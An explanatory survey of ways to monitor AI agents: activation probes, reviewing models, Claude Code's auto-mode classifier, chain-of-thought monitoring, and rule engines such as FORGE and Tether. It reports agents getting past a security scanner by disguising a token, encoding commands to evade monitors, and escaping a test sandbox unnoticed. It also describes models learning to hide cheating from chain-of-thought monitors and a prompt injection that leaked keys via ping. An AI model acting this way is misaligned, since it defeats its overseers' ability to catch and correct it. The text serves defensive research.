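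Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to improve programs step by step, tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived by itself at a design similar to MultiMax.

The selected probe was nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. The probe's error was 2.6% and Flash's was 2.0% on a combined measure that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

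A cascade of the probe and Flash did better than either alone. The probe decides the clear cases, and Flash decides only those with probe scores between two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade could consult Flash in under 10% of cases and still miss fewer attacks than Flash alone. A cascade also beat Flash on the combined measure at about 1/50 of the cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

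Attackers who adapt remain a problem. For the disguised attacks in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and the selected probe missed twice as many of them as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The misses also weaken the claim that probes can use the decoded request, because the researchers had checked that the disguised prompts drew harmful answers, which means the model had decoded them. The evidence may have been in the activations, but a probe learns to recognise only the patterns in its training examples. Google has still deployed probes in its public Gemini products, which makes sense because they take so little compute.

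### A probe and a classifier together

Anthropic's system of January 2026 uses a linear probe to decide which exchanges need a closer check. The probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The verdict depends on both:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

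In uncertain cases, Google's cascade replaces the probe's verdict with Flash's. Anthropic keeps the probe's score because the probe and the classifier make partly different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic and used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and 8 times less than the cascade of two text classifiers. Red teamers then attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours. In 198,000 attempts, they found one serious failure, and no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

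The paper presents this as the strongest protection of any system it tested, but there were too few failures to show that. At the text-only cascade's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced fewer than two failures. The text-only cascade also flagged slightly less traffic, at 0.036%. The solid result is the saving in compute, which makes it practical for a provider to check every token of every conversation.

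### Finding the harmful step in a long session

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tried to build a probe accurate enough to work without a language model behind it. They work at Reflection AI, and their Iris Cyber Probe detects when the company's Beam model is helping with cyberattacks. An agent's session can run to 200,000 tokens and contain one harmful step among dozens of ordinary ones. A probe that only detects that a session is harmful can't identify which step the harness should stop.

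The probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads a single layer. Unlike a linear probe, it has a memory, a list of 128 numbers that it updates at every token, so each score also reflects earlier messages. Its training labels are also more detailed. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and labelled each one separately by working through a fixed set of questions. The researchers used more than a million labelled chunks. Otherwise identical probes trained with one label per conversation scored 0.64 at locating harmful requests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training with chunk labels raised the score to 0.90.

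The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. The probe then detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in new conversations. Kimi K3, an open-weight model used as a text monitor with the same limit on false alarms, detected 72.7%.

That gap overstates the advantage of activations over text. The probe was trained on labels from the same process that labelled the test, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, 10.8% against 7.2%. Its advantage was in finding where the harm occurred, since the two were almost equal, at 94.1% and 92.6%, at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm.

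On single requests outside an agent session, the text classifiers did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions and the text classifiers flagged at most 0.09%, although the probe scored every token and the classifiers scored whole sessions.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged by the end of the response fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this result doesn't measure how well the probe would detect attacks by someone trying to evade it.

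They also measured the probe's overhead on real hardware. With 64 simultaneous users and the model running on four GPUs, a probe sharing one of those GPUs reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own fifth GPU cut the loss in output to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware. The probe does very little arithmetic, but moving the activations and waiting for scores take time.

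### Running a probe in a live engine

A probe also needs software that copies activations out of a running engine and sends them to the probe. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that does this. It works with vLLM, an inference engine that many companies use to serve open models, and with a simpler engine that handles one conversation at a time.

The first difficulty is that vLLM processes many users' requests together. At each step it stacks their tokens into one table of activations, with a row for each token but no record of which user it belongs to. Suppose one step processes three tokens of Ana's new prompt and one token each of the replies to Ben and Chloe. Rows 0 to 2 then belong to Ana, row 3 to Ben and row 4 to Chloe. By the next step, Ben's reply may be finished and someone else's prompt may occupy his row. Matching a row to the wrong user could end Ben's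 conversation because of something Chloe asked, so Undercurrent works out the rows again at every step from the engine's schedule. If the engine has already processed $c$ tokens of a request, and the requests ahead of it take up $o$ rows, then row $o+\ell$ holds that request's token number $c+\ell$, counting from zero.

The library also has to copy the right numbers. For some models, vLLM postpones part of a layer's calculation until the next layer, so a simple copy of the layer's output misses most of what the probe was trained on. The probe would still produce scores, but they would be meaningless. Khatri checks for this by running the same model in both engines and comparing the activations token by token.

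A developer then chooses whether each probe runs inline, where it can abort the request, or asynchronously. An asynchronous probe takes activations from a queue while the model keeps writing, and only reports what it finds. If the probe is too slow, the queue fills up. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that took a tenth of a second per token. When the library discarded activations that didn't fit in the queue, the model wrote at its usual speed but the probe missed about half of them. When the library waited for space in the queue instead, the probe missed none, but the model wrote at half speed.

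Inline probes can have a time limit. If a probe exceeds it or crashes, the developer's setting determines whether it fails open or closed. After five such failures in a row, the library stops using the time limit for that probe and logs a warning. Time limits work badly in vLLM because all the requests in a batch move forward together, so a slow probe on one request delays the others.

Even an inline abort takes effect late. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so the model generates at least one more token after the probe flags the output, and sometimes a few more when the server is busy. This is often harmless for an agent, because the harness can't run a half-written tool call, but a chat user may read a few extra words. Alfano and colleagues avoid the problem by holding back each token until its score arrives, which is partly why their users wait longer.

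The most serious practical limit is that Undercurrent works with only one minor version of vLLM, 0.28, because it relies on parts of the engine that vLLM's developers haven't documented and may change. A company that upgrades its engine to fix a security flaw may have to run without its probe until Undercurrent supports the new version. Khatri has also validated Undercurrent on vLLM with only one worker process, while large models usually need several. Using it with vLLM also requires the company to turn off an optimisation that makes GPUs faster. He measured the overhead only with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop without a GPU. The overhead was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, but he makes no claim about GPUs. He also warns that a probe should never be the only safety control.

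### Turning activations into sentences

A probe detects only what someone trained it to detect. That works for misuse by users, since a provider can list the forbidden topics in advance, and it can also work for some known kinds of misbehaviour by the model. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model is reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes that detect this signal in real time. But researchers can't train probes for problems they haven't thought of, so they also want tools that describe activations in words.

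One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a written description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers:

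$$\mathbf{x}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{description}\;\longrightarrow\;\hat{\mathbf{x}}.$$

Training rewards both copies when $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is close to $\mathbf{x}$, so the description has to contain enough information to reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$. Nobody has to label any examples. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A monitor that had only the model's text would have missed these cases.

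The weakness is that training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. The two copies could end up with wording that works as a code between them but misleads a human reader, or with fluent details that are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training continued. They also confirmed their main findings with other methods, but there is no time to do this when monitoring live traffic.

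Anthropic's Activation Oracles are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, so an investigator can ask something new without training another probe. In one test, an oracle could extract a secret word from a model that gave hints about the word but never stated it. The Jacobian lens is simpler. It uses one fixed calculation per layer to list the concepts a model is representing at that point. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the lens that filters out noisy data and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

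Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain networks completely, but it now prioritises work that can improve safety within about 18 months. According to Lindsey, that includes investigating why models misbehaved in recent incidents and detecting misbehaviour that a model's text doesn't reveal. He considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. OpenAI already uses activations in its internal monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as "Layer 0", below a model that reviews agents' work and an agent that investigates suspicious cases.

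### What a probe can and cannot cover

A probe can detect only what the model represents. If an agent is about to refund the wrong customer because it has confused two accounts, its activations may look the same as for a correct refund. Probes are therefore better suited to detecting harmful intent, deception or a dangerous topic than to detecting honest mistakes. They can stop a reply or an unfinished tool call, or send the case to a slower check, but they can't undo a tool call that has already run.

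A probe is small, but its trusted base also includes the engine, the code that matches activations to requests, the training labels, the threshold and the model whose activations it reads. Unlike a text filter, a probe works only with the model it was trained on, and it can become less accurate when that model is updated.

Anyone who runs the inference engine can switch the probe off, including anyone who has downloaded the model's weights. An agent normally has no access to the engine that runs it, but it might still defeat a probe by changing its own activations. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether a model deliberately trying to evade monitoring could do this. They consider the question especially important if developers use probe scores in training, since a model could then learn to produce activations that score well while still misbehaving.

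## The case for a second model that reviews an agent's work

An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. While working on a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to fetch them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token. The model then disguised the token so the scanner no longer recognised it. It wrote openly, in its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner, so anyone who read the full record would have understood what the scanner had missed.

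Something similar could happen in the online shop. If a manager has to approve refunds above 200 euros, an agent can split a 540-euro refund into three of 180. Each refund passes the rule, and the email to the customer is harmless. The agent's activations may not look like those of an attack either, because the agent is trying to help. A developer could add a rule about daily totals, but only after thinking of the trick. The case for a reviewing model is that nobody can list all such tricks in advance. Only a capable reader of the whole record can judge whether a series of actions serves the user, because that depends on what the user asked for, what the agent found out along the way and what it did next.

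Agents can produce too much text for people to review. A person needs roughly 50 hours to read a million tokens. When the evaluation group METR investigated a swarm of agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help them and were still unsure whether the models' answers were accurate.

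### From the log to the response

The first step is logging. The harness records the user's request, the model's reasoning and messages, and every tool call and result. The model's host can keep a second record of all the text that enters and leaves the model. Neither record is complete. If an agent writes and runs a script, both records contain the script, but establishing what it did may require logs from the operating system or the network.

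Software then selects which records to review. A company that can't afford to review everything might take a random sample. Suppose that it selects a fraction $r$ of its records, that the reviewing model flags a bad record with probability $q$, and that agents misbehave in the same way in $k$ separate sessions. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

$$P=1-(1-rq)^k.$$

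If a reviewer sees a random 5% of an agent's records and flags 90% of the bad ones it sees, it has a 4.5% chance of catching a problem that occurs once and a 90% chance of catching at least one instance of a problem that occurs fifty times. Reviewing a small sample is therefore a reasonable way to find recurring problems, but it will probably miss a single disaster.

The reviewing model receives each selected record with written instructions, which must explain what the agent was allowed to do and what counts as a problem. Without them, an authorised security test looks much like an attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks outside organisations that test its models' hacking skills to give their monitors the scope of each exercise.

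The model then scores the record. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in which a model graded sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured harm, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A single score for "badness" would mix up the two. Deleting a database scores high on both scales if the user ordered it, in which case the agent has done its job, but only on the first if the agent came up with the deletion itself.

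People review the records that score above a threshold, including the false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI reviewers caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agents' logs, but only 40% of their flags were right. That share would be lower in ordinary traffic if misbehaviour is rarer there. People can also mistake correct flags for false alarms. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in its training environments, and it found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

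In the last step, someone responds by stopping the agent, withdrawing its credentials or repairing the damage. Developers can also turn the case into a test for later models. OpenAI did this with failures of its long-running model, and found that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

### Reviewing afterwards and approving beforehand

An offline reviewer can see what the agent did after an action as well as before it. Copying a customer list may look like a routine backup until the agent uploads the copy to a public website an hour later. But an offline reviewer sees the upload only after the list is public. An inline reviewer could block the upload, but it has to decide within seconds.

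OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model reviews the whole sequence of steps as it grows. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The test is weak evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of misbehaviour, because OpenAI already knew about these incidents when it built them. The low severity rating is also generous for one miss, in which the agent issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out.

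In most coding agents, the user has traditionally reviewed each risky action before it runs by clicking "approve" or "reject". Claude Code's users approve 97% of these prompts. To find out how carefully people check them, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed flat.

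The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The testers were probably less careful because they weren't working on their own code, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, reviewed 99.9% of the agents' traffic. It received everything the agent had received and done, including tool calls and chain of thought. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes, which is quick for an offline review but too slow to stop a command that takes one second.

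The monitor found agents that had encoded commands to get them past monitors, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. In one case, an agent was asked "What is the time" hundreds of times and began to answer with instructions of its own, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI considered this extreme confusion rather than a serious attack.

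OpenAI sorted the behaviours by rough frequency, using labels such as "rare" and "never". It found no real cases of sabotage, scheming (secretly pursuing another goal) or sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). The usual problem was an agent too eager to work around a restriction to finish the user's task.

The "never" is only as reliable as the monitor. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, as well as other cases, but employees report only what they notice. A model that deliberately hid its actions might escape both the monitor and the employees. Critics also objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to check itself. An OpenAI researcher replied that several monitors, including older models, review each record. In a statement of research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) raise the wider problem that people may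 struggle to verify oversight done by AI.

By October, OpenAI had expanded the single reviewer into a series of layers: the probes, the reviewing model and the investigative agent, followed by an automated investigation and human responders. An investigative agent can in principle look for evidence outside the flagged transcript, which a model that only scores the transcript can't do. OpenAI now tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which is a harder test than comparing it with employees' reports. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside review that found gaps in the coverage of the system as it stood in July.

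### Anthropic's offline monitors

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats monitoring after the fact separately from measures that block an action. In August 2026, one offline monitor, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed all the output that reasoning models produced in common agent harnesses, but only 5% of another category of reasoning output that involved tools. A second, the newer Opus 4.8, received the prompts as well as the output and reviewed 25% of the high-impact tool calls from common coding harnesses.

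At the end of August, after Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. It acknowledged that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic has since added an inline classifier to its own evaluations. If a model tries to escape its test environment, the classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

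### Auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode applies the same idea to customers' agents. Since August, it has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what happens when the agent proposes an action:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
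2. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that answers with a single token, block or allow. Its instructions are to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the answer is "block", the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, so that the agent can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

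The first pass blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and the second pass cut this to 0.4%. But the complete system missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history. These misses matter more than a simple count would show, because interpreting what a user meant is exactly what a reviewing model should do better than a fixed rule.

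Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's reasoning, its messages and the results of its tools. Otherwise the classifier could read a persuasive excuse from the agent, or instructions aimed at it in a web page. In Anthropic's tests, adding the removed text back made the classifier worse at spotting overeager actions. But without that text, if an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Still, the test result counts against the simplest case for a reviewing model, which assumes that more of the record is always better.

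Sub-agents need extra checks because their instructions come from another agent. If a classifier receives only the sub-agent's session, every task appears to have a user's authorisation. Auto mode therefore checks a task when the main agent delegates it, and checks the sub-agent's full action history before the results go back to the main agent.

Later tests were mostly favourable. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An independent test of prompt injection found that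 none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off, so the test is evidence about the models and almost no evidence about auto mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Chain of thought as evidence

Offline monitors can make more use of an agent's reasoning than auto mode does. The chain of thought may reveal why the agent took an action. For example, an agent that opens a configuration file could be looking for a setting or for someone else's password. Models have also tended to need to write out their reasoning on hard problems, so a complicated plan was likely to appear in the text. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) showed that a language model could detect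 cheating by monitoring another model's chain of thought.

The same research found that training can ruin this evidence. When OpenAI penalised models for "bad thoughts" during training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a test and loses 0.5 if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time and cheating always works. Honesty then earns 0.3 points on average, cheating openly earns 0.5, and cheating without writing down the plan earns 1, so training favours hidden cheating because it strengthens whatever earns the most.

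Developers can try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, but they sometimes include it by mistake. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on the chain of thought. It froze changes to its production training environments for about a month to fix this and other faults. When it later added a monitor to its riskier training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

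A chain of thought can also be incomplete when nobody has trained against it, because a capable model may not need to write its reasoning down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this as part of monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to warn that oversight was likely to erode. Seven months later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

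According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

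Monitoring actions alone doesn't avoid the problem. In another AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. It was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The test suggests that monitors are becoming less effective against newer models, though it doesn't measure how often agents escape in practice. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

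A plan to cheat in an agent's chain of thought is strong evidence of a problem, but innocent reasoning is only weak evidence that there isn't one. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Monitors therefore also need good records of what the agent did.

### Complete logs, wherever agents run

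A reviewing model can use anything in the log. If the log contains both the complaint and the account number, for example, the model could notice a refund to the wrong customer, which filters and probes tend to miss. People can later use the log to correct the model's mistakes, but neither they nor the model can review what the log leaves out.

An inline reviewer can stop a tool call, and a monitor like OpenAI's can pause a session. An offline reviewer's usefulness depends on the response to its alarms, so someone has to be available to act on them. All three rely on the logging software, the instructions and the reviewing model.

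Covering every agent is the hardest part, because agents run in so many places. A company may log everything in its standard harness and still miss agents on laptops, in researchers' own scripts, in training runs, and in tests on a partner's servers. The unmonitored 0.1% of OpenAI's coding traffic in March came mainly from custom and local setups. This traffic is unlikely to be representative, since a custom setup may well lack other safeguards too. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, so good behaviour in logged sessions doesn't guarantee good behaviour in unlogged ones.

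Whoever runs the logging system can turn the review off. An employee can accidentally avoid it by starting an agent outside the standard harness, and an agent can avoid it if it can start a copy of itself somewhere unlogged. A company can close many of these gaps by putting the controls on its own model servers, because any agent that uses the company's models has to call those servers, whichever harness it runs in. Anthropic is building such controls so that its employees can't accidentally run agents with weaker safeguards.

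## The case for fixed rules enforced outside the model

When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode misses a dangerous action, it has usually misjudged what the user agreed to. Many security engineers would let the model propose anything and use ordinary software with written rules to determine what happens. They think the last check before an action should not depend on getting a model to behave, or on a second model's interpretation of the first.

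*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes the fullest argument for this view. An operating system checks a program's requests whether or not the program is honest. The paper proposes treating the model the same way, so that the protection should hold even if the model is confused, manipulated or misaligned. Li and colleagues found that agent developers have mostly assumed instead that the model will cooperate. Of 116 mechanisms described in operating-system textbooks, 65 have no counterpart in agents, and most of those are protections.

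The argument rests partly on the record of model-based defences, which attackers have repeatedly evaded, first in image recognition and then in language models. Attackers can also design attacks that get past a model and its guard together. With fixed rules, engineers can explain a decision by pointing to a rule, and they can check the rules before anyone attacks. Tightening a rule also leaves every earlier prohibition in place, whereas retraining a classifier against a new attack might weaken it against an old one. Brooker (2026), an engineer who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services (AWS), sums up this view in the title *Agent Safety is a Box*.

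A fixed rule can still restrict the wrong thing. In one real attack that the position paper analyses, a hidden instruction in a code file told Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out with `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran `ping` without asking. Before `ping` contacts a computer, it looks up the computer's name on the network, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker. The rule depended on which command the agent ran, but preventing the leak required controlling where the keys went. The paper classifies all eleven attacks it studied as involving information flowing somewhere it should not have gone.

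### The parts of a policy module

The online shop's rule that a manager must approve refunds above 200 euros is written as a short statement in a formal language. A deciding engine compares each proposed refund with the rule and returns "allow" or "deny", always giving the same answer for the same facts. An enforcement point holds the tool call until the answer arrives, then runs it or blocks it. The module may also keep state, a record of what has happened so far, such as the manager's approval or the total refunded that day.

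The module can fail if the rule is wrong, if a tool call reaches the payment system without passing the enforcement point, or if the engine receives false facts. For example, if the agent itself fills in the "manager approved" field incorrectly, a correct rule will allow an improper refund.

Companies can already buy such modules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a policy engine attached to a gateway between agents and their tools. Security staff can edit the rules, written in a language called Cedar, without changing the agent's code. According to AWS, the engine enforces these rules on tool traffic routed through the gateway. AWS argues that the approach scales only if policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

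A system can also enforce rules lower in the stack. NVIDIA's OpenShell is a sandbox whose written policy controls which files, credentials and network addresses an agent can use. The operating system's kernel enforces the isolation, so the restrictions also apply to scripts the agent writes.

### From single calls to sequences

Cedar evaluates each request separately, which makes its decisions fast and easy to predict. But a rule that limits the size of a single refund can't catch an agent that splits a large refund into small ones, because that requires keeping state across requests.

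InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports on a language whose rules can refer to what the agent has already done. A Dogwood rule could forbid uploading a file if the agent had copied customer data into it during the past day. But the agent might copy the data to a temporary file first, and then copy that file. The developer needs another rule for two copies and yet another for three. If an agent has $m$ ways to copy a file, covering every chain of up to $k$ copies takes

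$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$$

patterns. With three ways to copy and chains of up to three copies, that is 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 patterns, and a chain of four copies escapes them all.

FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, developed, solves this with rules that refer to themselves. It records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Suppose an agent has to summarise a supplier's document, which contains a hidden instruction to email company secrets to an outsider. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to send the email. FORGE can block it with rules like these, where the arrow means "if" and $\wedge$ means "and":

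$$\text{tainted}(e)\Leftarrow \text{influenced}(d,e)\wedge\text{tainted}(d)$$

$$\text{deny}(a)\Leftarrow \text{external}(a)\wedge\text{tainted}(a)\wedge\text{secret}(a)$$

The first line passes a mark called "tainted" from an event $d$ to any event $e$ that it influenced, however long the chain. The mark starts at the supplier's document, and a similar rule spreads the mark "secret" from the confidential file. The attempted email carries both marks and is addressed to an outsider, so FORGE refuses it. FORGE would allow an email that depended only on the supplier's document.

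FORGE intercepts actions inside the agent's own program. It wraps the functions that start tools and send web requests, and pauses each action until the engine decides whether to allow it. The engine checks users' credentials itself, so the agent can't gain a manager's permissions just by claiming to act for one. When FORGE blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason, and the agent can try a permitted alternative.

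Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no forbidden action will run if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts accurately describe what happened. A program that opens a raw network connection, for example, breaks the first condition because it bypasses the functions FORGE has wrapped. The guarantee also covers only the rules as written. Other teams use language models to draft rules. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) check these drafts with a logic solver before deployment. Many policy modules come with no proof. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a harness that separates the model's proposals from the host's authorisation, but they claim no formal guarantee.

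### What the rules cost in unfinished work

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool results. The comparison agent already had a simple defence, which repeated the user's request after each batch of results. Attacks succeeded against it in 14.1% of runs. Adding FORGE, with rules about where each action's details came from, reduced the rate to 0.9%. But the share of the 97 harmless tasks that the agent finished also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

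A stricter policy refused important actions whenever the agent's context contained untrusted text. It let through 0.6% of attacks, hardly fewer than the less strict one, and the agent finished only 33.2% of the harmless tasks. The position paper calls the underlying problem "label explosion". Any part of a language model's context can influence its output, so a cautious monitor must treat each output as depending on all of it. After an agent has read a few web pages and a confidential file, everything it writes counts as both untrusted and secret.

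Rules made agents more successful on $\tau^2$-Bench, which simulates customer service. FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although one of the three models did slightly worse in each domain. The results probably differ from AgentDojo's because the tasks differ. An airline has precise rules on cancellations, and an agent that breaks one has usually failed the task, so blocking the action and explaining why gives the agent a chance to recover. In AgentDojo, agents often have to act on text from outsiders, which the policies restrict.

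### Running a command before deciding on it

FORGE works best when each tool does one known thing, such as sending an email. But coding agents mostly use a shell, a tool that runs any command they type. The command `python tidy.py` might tidy a folder or upload it to a stranger. Software often can't determine which from the text of the command, and running it to find out could upload the folder.

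Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a way around this, which they developed at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities. Tether runs the command but keeps its effects provisional until a policy has approved them:

1. Tether places a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into a temporary folder.
2. A tracing program records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write to it, start another program or connect to a network.
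3. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request. Tether checks everything the command has done up to that point, then forwards the request or drops it.
4. An inference step turns the system calls, of which there may be thousands, into a short list of actions. There are eleven kinds, including reading, copying, deleting, uploading and gaining administrator rights.
5. The monitor checks these actions against the policy. If it allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it throws the temporary layer away.

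The inference step keeps a list of the files each process has read. When a process writes to a file, Tether treats the result as a copy if the process has read one other file, or as a combination if it has read several. When a program prints to the screen, Tether assumes that the agent has read every file the program read.

System calls don't show which bytes went where. A script might read `a.txt` and then write an unrelated sentence to `b.txt`, and Tether would still treat this as information moving from one to the other. Sistla and colleagues chose this assumption because it errs toward false alarms instead of missed leaks.

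### Labels that follow the data

A sensitivity label records how confidential a piece of data is. In Tether's tests, the labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. A separate scale marks data as Trusted or Untrusted and works the same way. Whoever sets up the task assigns the initial labels, for example by marking every file with a certain name as Secret.

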